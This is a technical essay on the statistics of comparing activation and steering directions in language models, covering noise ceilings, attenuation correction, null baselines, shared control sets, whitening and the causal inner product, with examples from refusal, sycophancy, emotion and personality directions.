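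The number of pairs needed depends on the behaviour. Reaching a cosine of .95 between independent vectors takes 19$t$ pairs, which is 32 pairs when $t$ is 1.7 and about 460 when it is 24. Refusal directions seem to need relatively few. Joad and colleagues found cosines of .96 to .99 between directions extracted from different samples of 32 prompts, which implies a $t$ of at most 1.3. When they extracted the directions for Gemma again from up to 128 prompts of each kind, the steering results changed by no more than .04.

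### Correcting an observed cosine for noise

The ceiling also makes it possible to estimate what the cosine between two directions would be without sampling noise. Let $u$ and $v$ be two noisy directions with split-half cosines $r_u$ and $r_v$, both for the sample sizes actually used. If the errors are independent, noise lowers the expected cosine by a factor of $\sqrt{r_u r_v}$, so one can divide by that factor:

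$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(u, v)}{\sqrt{r_u \, r_v}}$$

This is the correction for attenuation, which Spearman introduced in 1904 for correlations between test scores. Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine of .60, and their split-half cosines are .95 and .80. The square root of .95 × .80 is .87, which is the highest cosine to expect even if the underlying directions are identical. Dividing .60 by .87 gives a corrected cosine of .69. The correction adds only .09, so noise doesn't explain most of the gap between .60 and 1.

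The correction can also change whether two directions count as the same concept. The speech model's "angry" and "surprise" directions had a cosine of .60. The split-half cosine for "angry" was .65, and if "surprise" is equally noisy, the corrected value is .92, which would make the two directions almost the same. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the split-half cosines are at least .91 except for some image vectors, which range from .45 to .84, so the correction would change only comparisons involving those vectors by much.

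### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes that the two directions have independent errors, but this assumption fails when they come from the same prompts. Varshney used the same prompts to extract a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from a copy compressed to 8-bit weights. The cosine between the two directions was .9999, although the split-half cosine was only .983. Whatever was peculiar to those prompts affected both directions equally. The .9999 shows that compression hardly changed the direction, but it is no evidence that a new set of prompts would give the same one.

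Related prompts, like identical ones, can produce shared errors that inflate the cosine between two directions. Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions from messages written in Hausa with directions from the same messages after machine translation into English and back. In one model the split-half cosines were .76 and .73. Scaled up to the full sample with the Spearman-Brown formula, these imply a ceiling of .86, but the observed cosine was .93. The corrected cosine would be 1.08, which is impossible. All 15 such comparisons exceeded their ceilings. With less similar texts, shared errors could raise a true cosine of .6 to .8, which would be harder to detect because .8 is a plausible value.

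Template effects are harder to catch because they can inflate the ceiling itself. If every prompt in a dataset has the same wording around its question, both halves contain that wording, and its effect counts as part of $m$. The split-half cosine then measures how well the direction replicates with new questions in the same template. Measuring how well it replicates with a new template requires putting different templates in different halves.

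The reliability used in the correction must also match the sample size behind the directions being compared. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, note that correcting an average of several measurements requires the reliability of that average, not of a single measurement. For directions, the usual mistake would be to extract two directions from full datasets and then divide their cosine by split-half cosines. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of .60, and the split-half cosine is .50 for each dataset. Dividing .60 by .50 gives 1.2, which is above the maximum for a cosine. The Spearman-Brown formula adjusts each split-half value to .67 for the full dataset, and the corrected cosine is then .90.

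The ceiling should also come from the same model as the direction. Varshney compressed a copy of the model to 4-bit weights, and the direction extracted from it had a cosine of .965 with the original. Compression can add noise of its own, so Varshney measured the split-half cosine inside the 4-bit model and got .980, with a standard deviation of .005 across 200 random splits. The observed .965 is more than two standard deviations lower. It is also lower than expected from noise alone for two directions extracted from the same prompts, so the direction probably did move.

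The correction is useless when the ceiling is very low. In one comparison by Said and colleagues, between original and human-translated Yoruba, the observed cosine was .058, with an approximate 95% interval from −.16 to .28. Dividing the cosine by the expected ceiling of .082 gives .71, which looks like a substantial similarity, but both the cosine and the ceiling are hardly distinguishable from zero.

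Li and Ni found the same failure on a larger scale when they correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier. In 70 of 100 image categories, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, so that they err towards correcting too little. Their significance test is for scores on many separate items and does not apply directly to directions. A simple substitute is to leave the cosine uncorrected whenever the confidence interval for either split-half cosine includes zero.

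### Precision and the right label

A high split-half cosine shows that the extraction is precise, but not that the direction represents the concept it is named after. If the examples of a behaviour are always longer than the contrasting ones, length is part of $m$, and more data will only make the estimate of $m$ more precise.

Said and colleagues found an extreme case in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they averaged activations over all tokens, the Yoruba "sentiment" direction had a split-half cosine of .94 at the layer with the best agreement. But at that layer, its absolute cosine with a direction that separates long messages from short ones was .997. They therefore excluded any layer where the overlap with length was .15 or more, which removes one known confounder but not any they did not think of.

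Removing a confounder does not always change a direction's stability. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) extracts directions for chemical properties from a model of molecules, both from the raw property values and after subtracting what other variables could explain. Refitting on random resamples of the data gave median cosines close to 1 for nearly all properties in both cases. A reader could not tell from these cosines alone which set of directions still contained the confounders.

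Changing the way the examples express the behaviour is a harder test. Braun extracted vectors for the same 36 behaviours with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors converged fastest when the prompt left the answer blank and either told the model how to behave or showed it five worked examples. With these prompts, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above .95 with the reference vector for most behaviours. Yet the vectors from these different kinds of prompt had cosines of only .32 to .44 with one another, and across all seven kinds the range was .07 to .86. Sampling noise can't account for such low values when the ceilings it sets are so high. Part of the fast convergence is probably because each behaviour's instruction was the same in every pair, so the effect of its wording never averaged out.

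Biologists also distinguish sampling precision from reproducibility when they switch off genes and record how the cells change. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) splits the cells at random and takes the cosine between the two halves' average changes, but only as a check on sampling precision. To test reproducibility, it compares different guides, the molecules that direct the gene-editing tool to its target, aimed at the same gene. After adjustment for effect size, how consistently the cells changed had almost no relation to how well the guides agreed, with a rank correlation of .006 across 104 genes. For activation directions, the equivalent of a different guide would be a new set of prompts written independently for the same behaviour.

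## What similarity unrelated directions would show

The split-half cosine is about the highest value to expect from two directions that represent the same thing. To interpret a value below it, a researcher also needs a null baseline, the distribution of cosines between directions that have no concept in common. Different ways of building this baseline give very different results. In the open model Qwen3-14B, uniformly random directions never come near a cosine of .5 with an extracted sycophancy direction, while directions made by flipping labels at random exceed .5 a quarter of the time.

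### Uniformly random directions

The simplest baseline uses directions drawn uniformly from the whole activation space. Take one fixed unit vector and rotate the axes so that it lies along the first of them. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

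$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

With 4,096 coordinates this is 1/64, or .016, and a cosine of .05 is already more than three standard deviations from 0.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses this baseline to compare vectors extracted from text with vectors extracted from images, in models that generate both. A cosine counts as above chance if it exceeds $2/\sqrt d$, or about .03, and 30 of 42 comparisons in two of the models pass. In the model UniAR, the text and image vectors for happy versus sad have a cosine of .47, about 30 standard deviations above 0. But the vectors for clean versus dirty in another model, Liquid, also pass with a cosine of .08, which means that a step along one moves the activation only 8% as far along the other.

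Beating this baseline is weak evidence that two directions are the same concept, because extracted directions are never uniformly random. They come from the activations of a trained model, which keep to a small part of the space. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the additions each layer of a Llama model makes to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Between additions that neighbouring layers made to different tokens, the cosines had a standard deviation of .033, twice the value for random directions. A cosine of −.1 is therefore about three standard deviations in size in that model, while the formula for random directions would make it more than six.

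### Few effective dimensions

The usual measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really occupies is the participation ratio. With $\lambda_i$ for the variances along the principal components, it is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, $D$ is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, $D$ is 18²/90, or 3.6, because half of the variance is along a single axis.

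This number also gives the spread of the cosines. For two independent vectors with mean 0 and these variances, the expected squared inner product is $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the expected squared length of each vector is $\sum_i \lambda_i$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

which equals $1/\sqrt d$ only if the vectors vary equally in all $d$ dimensions.

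*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured $D$ in small transformers with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. $D$ fell to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Cosines between uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions have a spread of .036, but with $D$ at 10 the spread is .32. A cosine of .3 would be more than eight standard deviations from zero with the first spread and less than one with the second. These values of $D$ describe individual activations, so they are only a rough guide to the spread for difference-of-means directions. Extracting many directions and computing $D$ from them would give a better estimate.

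### The common mean, and what subtraction removes

Activations also tend to share a large mean, so any two of them point in similar directions from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports this effect for the average activation of each token type in GPT-2. In the last layer, the centre of these averages is 379 units from the origin, and a typical average lies about .3 times that distance from the centre. If two vectors share a mean of length $L$ and each differs from it by $\rho L$ in unrelated directions, their cosine is $1/(1+\rho^2)$. This gives .92 for the last layer, where $\rho$ is about .3, and .61 for the early and middle layers, where $\rho$ is about .8.

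Measured cosines are similarly high. In UniAR's middle layers, pairs of random text activations have an average cosine of .75. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares activations for 169 demographic groups at one layer of a language model and finds a median cosine of .90. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the highest values. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, even random word pairs had cosines near 1.000, because one early token's activation was large enough to dominate the average, so they had to exclude that token.

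A difference of means removes the shared mean and anything else the two sets of examples have in common, so high cosines between raw activations don't imply that cosines between the extracted directions are inflated. The shared mean inflates cosines between directions made without a contrast, such as the average activation over texts in one style. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) corrects for this by subtracting the overall mean activation.

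Subtracting the shared component doesn't make the variation less concentrated, though. After *Readable, Faithful, Used* removed it, three principal components still held 31%, 20% and 12% of the remaining variance. These three shares keep $D$ below 6.7, however the other 37% is distributed. Unrelated vectors with that pattern of variance would have cosines of about .4, positive or negative.

### Flipping the labels

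Unlike these baselines, a sign-randomized null takes account of how a researcher built a particular direction. For each contrast pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which member counts as positive, then extracts a direction from the relabelled pairs. The researcher repeats this hundreds of times, keeping the texts, layer and formula the same.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared this null with two weaker ones. The researchers extracted a direction against sycophancy from 128 contrast pairs at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. As baselines, they generated 320 uniformly random directions, 320 random directions within the subspace of the activations' top eight principal components, and 320 sign-randomized directions. They steered the model with each direction on 128 test items and measured how far it shifted the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic of two answers.

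Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so before comparing directions, Luo and colleagues tuned the strength of each until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral prompts by the same amount. At its tuned strength, the real direction raised the preference score by 4.23 on average.

| Null family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Cosines of .5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with an effect above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Test of mean effect |
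|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | .014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .009 | Passed |
| Eight-component subspace | .338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .009 | Passed |
| Sign-randomized | .577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .016 | Failed |

The first spread matches $1/\sqrt d$ for the model's 5,120 coordinates. The second is close to $1/\sqrt 8$, or .354, the spread for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space. It would equal .354, apart from sampling error, if the sycophancy direction lay entirely inside the subspace. If only part of the direction does, the spread shrinks in proportion to the length of that part. The ratio .338/.354 is .95, so around nine tenths of the direction's squared length falls within eight dimensions out of 5,120. This is why random draws from the subspace are so much more similar to the sycophancy direction.

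The sign-randomized directions average to zero, but each one typically still has a sizable component along the real direction, which produces the spread of .577. Suppose the difference between the two members of every pair consists of 3 units along the average direction and 4 units in some direction of its own. With correct labels, the 3s from 100 pairs add up to 300, while the 4s largely cancel, leaving about 40. With random signs, the 3s partly cancel too, leaving about 30, positive or negative. The result is typically 30 units along the real direction and 40 across it, a cosine of .6 or −.6. With 10,000 pairs, the numbers would be 300 and 400, so the cosine would be the same.

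Luo and colleagues derive this in general. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and $u$ the unit vector along the average of all $n$ differences. With random signs, the component along $u$ has a standard deviation equal to the root mean square of $d_i \cdot u$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The length of the whole vector is about the root mean square of $\lVert d_i\rVert$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The two factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel, and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

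$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

For the sycophancy pairs, $A$ is .606, close to the measured .577. The researchers also simulated the null for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, using only models from two related Qwen series. The spread ranged from .44 to .92, and $A$ predicted it with a correlation of .98 and an average error of .075. The approximation is less accurate when the pair differences vary a lot in length.

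Collecting more pairs therefore does not narrow this baseline, and collecting cleaner pairs widens it, because $A$ is high when the pairs agree with one another. The baseline also depends on how the examples are paired. Braun uses a closely related measure, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, and notes that re-pairing the examples changes this measure but not the vector. The same is true of $A$, so two researchers with identical texts and identical directions could get different sign-randomized nulls if they matched the examples differently.

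### What the steering tests showed

The sycophancy direction failed against the sign-randomized null because four of the relabelled directions had a larger effect. Those four were near copies of the real direction, with cosines of .80, .86, .87 and .93 to it. Among the relabelled directions, cosine with the real direction and size of effect had a rank correlation of .94.

Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the p-value is wrong. It is valid if the signs are exchangeable, meaning that without a real association either member of a pair would be equally likely to be the positive one. Their data can't fully confirm this because the positive answer in every pair began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so a preference for the word "No" would also count as a real association.

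A direction also had to pass a second test, on the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, to check that a good average did not hide many failures. For the sycophancy direction this value was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven items clearly the wrong way. The direction failed this test against all three nulls, and so did not meet the full set of preregistered criteria. The researchers had not established how often the second test would detect a real effect, so this failure is weak evidence against the direction.

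The criteria could be met. A direction for continuing English text in French passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a direction for less toxic text passed every test in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. All three passes became failures when the analysis allowed for slightly unequal odds between the signs.

The number of random draws matters too. With 320 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which the correction for three families triples to .0093, just under the threshold of .01. Luo and colleagues had started with 100 draws, too few for any direction to pass.

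Further tests raised doubts about the direction's name. On a new set of fact-checking claims, the preference score moved as intended in only one of three models, Qwen3-14B, and accuracy did not reliably improve in any. Another test used pairs of prompts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect from a direction for contradicting people. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but not in Qwen3-14B, human raters who read free-form answers found a reliable gain in corrected facts without a loss for users who were right.

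The 960 null directions also show that a comparison with random directions proves little about steering. Null directions with a cosine near 0 to the real direction had 29% of its steering effect, those near .3 had 73%, and those near .5 had 85%. A direction at a cosine of .3 is about 73 degrees from the real one, but would still be closer to it than nearly all uniformly random directions. These averages pool the three null families and come from one behaviour at one layer, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

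### Why shuffled labels don't stand in for other concepts

Label flipping tests whether the labels matter. If relabelled pairs give directions that steer just as well, the researcher has no evidence that the original labels picked out anything special. Comparing two extracted directions needs a different test, because unrelated concepts can also have valid labels. For example, a direction for long answers can come from valid labels, yet it may be similar to a sycophancy direction because flattering answers tend to be long.

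Using the sign-randomized null for that comparison can hide a real match or suggest a false one. When $A$ is .9, most relabelled directions are close to the original or to its exact opposite. A second team's direction will then have about the same cosine with them, up to sign, as with the original, so even a perfect replication would look like chance. The null is also always centred on 0, because a direction and its negative are equally likely under random signs. Directions for different concepts often have cosines well above 0 on average, so they can exceed this null without representing the same concept.

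*Molecules Meet Language* used separate controls to test whether a chemical property was predictable at all and whether its direction was too close to known confounders. For the first test, the researchers shuffled the labels, and prediction fell to zero, as it should. For the second, they compared the real directions with random ones, taking each direction's largest absolute cosine with any confounder. Taking this maximum only for the real directions would have made them look more aligned than chance. Uniformly random directions are still a weak baseline for this comparison, for the reasons above.

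### A shared control set

One source of positive cosines between unrelated concepts is the control set. Many researchers extract several directions by subtracting the same neutral examples from each set of concept examples. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and $c$ the average for the control. Assume that all three differ from a common centre by the same distance $s$, in mutually perpendicular directions. Measured from that centre,

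$$(a-c)\cdot(b-c) = a\cdot b - a\cdot c - b\cdot c + c\cdot c = s^2$$

because the first three products are zero. Both differences have a squared length of $2s^2$, so the cosine is exactly .5. Geometrically, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at $c$.

This is a calculation under assumptions that no real dataset meets exactly, but it is easy to relax the one about equal distances. If the control lies at a distance $r$ from the centre and the concepts at a distance $s$, the cosine is

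$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + s^2}$$

Unrelated directions have a similarity of .8 when the control is twice as far from the centre as the concepts, .2 when it is half as far, and 0 when it is at the centre.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured this inflation for 136 mathematical concepts, such as rings and metric spaces. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the concept vectors had a mean cosine of .80 with one another when the control was non-mathematical texts, and .73 when it was generic mathematical texts. By the formula, the two controls would be about 2.0 and 1.6 times as far from the centre as the concepts are. This fits the expectation that texts about cooking and law are further from texts about rings than other mathematical texts are. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average over all the concepts, the mean cosine was 0.

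The inflation also makes the vectors worse at telling structures apart. With the non-mathematical control, texts about a special case of a structure scored 98% as high on that structure's vector as the structure's own texts did, and texts about an unrelated structure scored 91% as high. After centring, the two figures were 76% and −3%. Pinneau and Newhouse described the same problem for loadings of one sign. Here, the common part comes from the control set.

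The four emotion directions in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* also share a control, a set of neutral recordings. Their leading common component holds 61% to 64% of their total squared length, close to the 62.5% that four directions with pairwise cosines of .5 would give. The match is partly coincidence, because "sad" is much less similar to the other three than they are to one another. Extracting the directions from different speakers gives each its own neutral recordings, which removes the shared sampling errors. But the directions can still look similar, because they all start from where neutral speech lies relative to emotional speech.

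Centring works well for Gangloff's large collection of concepts but badly for a handful of concepts. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if $k$ of them have equal length, their average cosine must be $-1/(k-1)$. This is negligible for 136 concepts but −.33 for four. Removing the whole common component from the emotion directions lowered the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from .69 to −.56, and steering towards anger almost stopped working. Removing half of it improved that steering. Part of the common component therefore belongs to the emotions themselves.

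A cleaner solution is to avoid the shared control. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasts between opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, from contrasts between a concept and its absence. Two directions built from opposite poles have no examples in common, so the calculation above gives them a cosine of 0. But behaviours like refusal have no obvious opposite except compliance, and Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions share a pool of benign prompts.

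### Other concepts as the baseline

These effects can all be present at once, and no formula combines them reliably. The most useful baseline therefore comes from running many other concepts through the same pipeline and computing the cosines between the resulting directions. This baseline includes any similarity that the layer, prompt format, control set or extraction method adds between unrelated directions.

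The largest example is *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), which extracted directions for 385 personality traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each direction runs between two poles, such as joyful and miserable. The model wrote replies as fictional characters known for one pole or the other, and the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of characters. The mean cosine across all 73,920 pairs of traits was .003.

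The way the traits are set up guarantees a mean cosine near zero, so this mean doesn't show that the traits are nearly independent, as random directions are. The choice to run a trait from joyful to miserable or from miserable to joyful is arbitrary, and reversing it changes the sign of all its cosines. Large positive and large negative values therefore cancel, so two traits with a cosine of .8 and two others with −.8 average 0.

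Reversing directions does not affect the spread of their cosines. Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio of 5.16 for the 385 directions, which implies a spread of about $1/\sqrt{5.16}$, or .44. This is far above the .017 expected for uniformly random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions. If the cosines were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of pairs would have a cosine above .5 in absolute value. A researcher who found a cosine of .5 between two directions for one trait and compared it only with the mean of .003 would badly overrate it.

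Many of the 385 traits are related, such as warm–cold and friendly–unfriendly. Geng and colleagues also had people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same traits, and the cosines between the model's directions correlated at .765 with the correlations between the human ratings. If that relationship is roughly linear, pairs of traits that people treat as unrelated would still have cosines with a spread of about .28. This is a better estimate for truly unrelated traits, and it is about 17 times the spread of random directions.

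The choice of baseline also changes the result of a replication test on the same data. Geng and colleagues extracted several directions for each trait, each from a different pair of characters. Directions for the same trait had a median similarity of .595, against .003 for different traits. By the formula for random directions, .595 is 36 standard deviations from 0. But similarities between the full directions for different traits have a standard deviation of .44, or roughly .30 after correcting for the extra noise in directions from a single pair. By that baseline, .595 is about two standard deviations from 0. The directions do carry information about their own traits, but a fair number of pairs for different traits would be just as similar.

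Persona vectors show the same overlap. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait and describe them as approximately orthogonal, but they also found similarities between vectors for different traits. For example, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine, perhaps because descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention.

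A researcher could build such a baseline for two sycophancy directions from different datasets by extracting directions for 50 other traits in the same two ways. Comparing each trait in the first set with every different trait in the second gives 2,450 cosines. The numbers of examples must match those used for the sycophancy directions, because noisier directions have lower cosines. Any sharing of control examples must match too. The researcher can then report the observed cosine as a percentile of the baseline. If the signs of the directions are arbitrary, all the cosines should be absolute values. When the sign is fixed, as it is for refusal directions, the baseline's mean matters as well as its spread.

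The 2,450 cosines are far from independent because each direction appears in 49 of them. Gangloff accounts for this by resampling whole concepts rather than pairs when computing confidence intervals, and the same approach works here.

The result also depends on which concepts go into the baseline. Almost any two sycophancy directions would look alike when compared with unrelated topics, such as chemistry and football. A list that includes flattery, agreeableness and politeness is a much harder test. It helps to fix the list before computing any cosines and to report the closest baseline concept by name. If a second sycophancy direction is no closer to the first than a politeness direction is, a high percentile among the other 49 traits does not show whether the second direction represents sycophancy or politeness.

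## Rotation and scaling within one model

The ceilings and baselines so far use the ordinary cosine, which weights every coordinate of an activation equally. Rotating the axes leaves this cosine unchanged, but stretching some axes more than others can change it to almost any value. The same two directions can therefore look like a failed replication in one set of coordinates and a successful one in another.

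### Rotating and stretching the axes

For a rotation matrix $Q$, the product $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, so

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\, v = u \cdot v$$

Setting $v = u$ shows that lengths don't change either, so the cosine stays the same. Multiplying all coordinates by a common factor also leaves the cosine unchanged, because the factor cancels.

The vectors $u$ = (1, 1) and $v$ = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 4, they become (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their inner product is 16 − 1 = 15 and each has length √17, so their cosine is 15/17, or about .88. Stretching the second coordinate by the same factor instead gives about −.88. In general, stretching the first coordinate by a factor $s$ gives a cosine of $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$. For any two directions that are not parallel, we can choose an invertible linear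 map that gives them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows on two small image classifiers that a network can undergo such a change without any change in its predictions. If the last layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output the same, because $D$ cancels. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, this changed none of the predictions but moved the cosines between activations by .13 on average. In a network for photographs, the cosines moved by .05. In both networks, between one and two of each activation's ten nearest neighbours changed.

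Language models have less freedom than this in the residual stream. Most models divide the activation by its overall size before each layer uses it. A rotation doesn't change that size, but a stretch changes it by different factors for different activations, so later weights can't fully undo the stretch. The freedom is greater inside an attention head, the component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. A head uses only the inner products between vectors called queries and vectors called keys, so stretching all the keys and shrinking the queries to match doesn't change the result. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosines among a head's keys are not a property of what the model computes. This particular argument does not apply to cosines in the residual stream.

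The cosine between two refusal directions in the residual stream is therefore a definite fact about that model, but it may not be a good measure of shared meaning. A coordinate with large values strongly affects the cosine whether or not later layers make much use of it.

Yao and colleagues also point out that steering vectors and the weights of a linear classifier change in opposite ways when activations are stretched. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1, and the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by four. The steering vector must become (4, 1) to have the same effect, and the classifier's weights must become (0.25, 1) to give the same scores. Their cosine falls to 0.47. Their inner product is still 2, because it equals the increase in the classifier's score from the steering step, which stays the same. The cosine between a difference-of-means direction and a classifier's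 weights can therefore be low solely because of how the coordinates are scaled.

### Centring and whitening

Centring, the mildest remedy, subtracts the average activation, on the assumption that the average carries no information about the concept. It doesn't change a difference-of-means direction or remove any of the dependence on scale.

Whitening deals with scale. As Cain explains, any stretch of the axes amounts to computing the ordinary cosine with a different matrix $G$ in the middle:

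$$\cos_G(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle_G}{\sqrt{\langle u, u\rangle_G\,\langle v, v\rangle_G}}, \qquad \langle x, y\rangle_G = x^\top G\, y$$

The ordinary cosine uses the identity matrix as $G$. Whitening uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which is equivalent to rescaling the space until the activations vary equally in all directions. If activations in the example have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, whitening turns (4, 1) and (4, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine falls from .88 to 0. Stretching the axes beforehand doesn't affect the whitened cosine, because the covariance matrix changes with the vectors and the two changes cancel.

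Whitening treats a step of one standard deviation as equal in every direction. This is reasonable if the largest variation in the activations comes from things like position and formatting, but not if the directions with little variation contain mostly noise, because whitening enlarges them too. The covariance also depends on the texts that supply the activations, so two researchers using different texts can whiten the same pair of directions and get different cosines.

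One can estimate how much noise whitening adds to a difference of means. Suppose there are $n$ examples of each kind, and that we know the covariance within each group exactly and whiten with it. The sampling error then has a variance of $2/n$ in every one of the $d$ dimensions, and its expected squared length is $2d/n$. If the true group means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart after whitening, the split-half cosine with $n$ examples of each kind per half is about

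$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2d}{n\,\delta^2}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 128 examples, $2d/n$ is 64. Even if the groups are 8 standard deviations apart, enough to tell them apart perfectly, the whitened split-half cosine is .5. At 3 standard deviations it is .12. Varshney's refusal directions, from the same number of prompts in a smaller model, had ordinary split-half cosines of about .98. We therefore can't infer the ceiling after whitening from the ceiling for the ordinary cosine.

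Real covariance matrices also contain errors. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, compare a safety direction, which separates refusals from harmful replies, with a reasoning direction, which separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. The whitened cosine between them is negative from layer 10 onwards in one Qwen2.5 model and from layer 4 onwards in another, and its magnitude averages about .13. They infer that improving a model's reasoning slightly but systematically reduces its safety.

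The two models have 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates, so a reliable covariance estimate requires thousands of activations. If a researcher had only 600 for the smaller model, at least 1,449 directions would have an estimated variance of zero, and the matrix would have no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.001, a direction with an estimated variance of 1 gets a weight of about 1, while a zero-variance direction gets a weight of 1,000. Any part of the two vectors that lies in the zero-variance directions can then dominate the result. Zhu and colleagues found a negative sign that recurs from layer to layer, which is some evidence against noise, but neighbouring layers share most of their content and so are not independent tests.

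A larger constant reduces this problem, but *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) notes that whitened similarities are exactly immune to stretching only if the covariance matrix is not shrunk towards a better-conditioned one. Using many more activations than coordinates is better than increasing the constant, if they are available.

### The causal inner product

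In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derive a metric from the structure of language. They start from the model's last step, which gives each token $y$ in the vocabulary a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma_y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma_y$ is the token's vector. Multiplying every $\gamma_y$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves these inner products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. Training depends only on the predictions, so it does not determine the choice of $A$.

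To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues add the principle that concepts should be perpendicular if they can vary independently, which they call being causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the same word can't make both changes. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes all causally separable pairs perpendicular.

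Finding one takes a further assumption. If we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should tell us nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this, Park and colleagues derive a family of inner products with $d$ free numbers. They have no principle for setting these numbers, so they set them all to 1 and get

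$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

This is whitening again, using the covariance of the token vectors rather than of the activations. The covariance is computed over the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it has no sampling error. But the concept directions are estimated from samples, some from as few as four pairs of words, and inverting the covariance can amplify the error in those estimates.

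Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it but, to the researchers' surprise, also under the ordinary inner product. The ordinary inner product did fail in some cases. The direction from common to rare words overlapped with many concepts it should be separable from, and the English-to-French direction looked unrelated to the French-to-German one. The causal inner product corrected both errors. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning at all, while the causal one still worked. The reliability of the ordinary cosine therefore seems to differ between models.

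For activation directions, the matrix in the middle of the formula must be $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ rather than its inverse, because activations transform in the opposite way to token vectors. The published formula would weight the directions the wrong way round. A step along $\lambda$ raises the score of token $y$ by $\lambda \cdot \gamma_y$, so the cosine under the corrected metric is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes caused by steps along the two directions. This metric therefore already compares directions by their effects on the output, and it avoids the noise problem because it doesn't divide by small variances.

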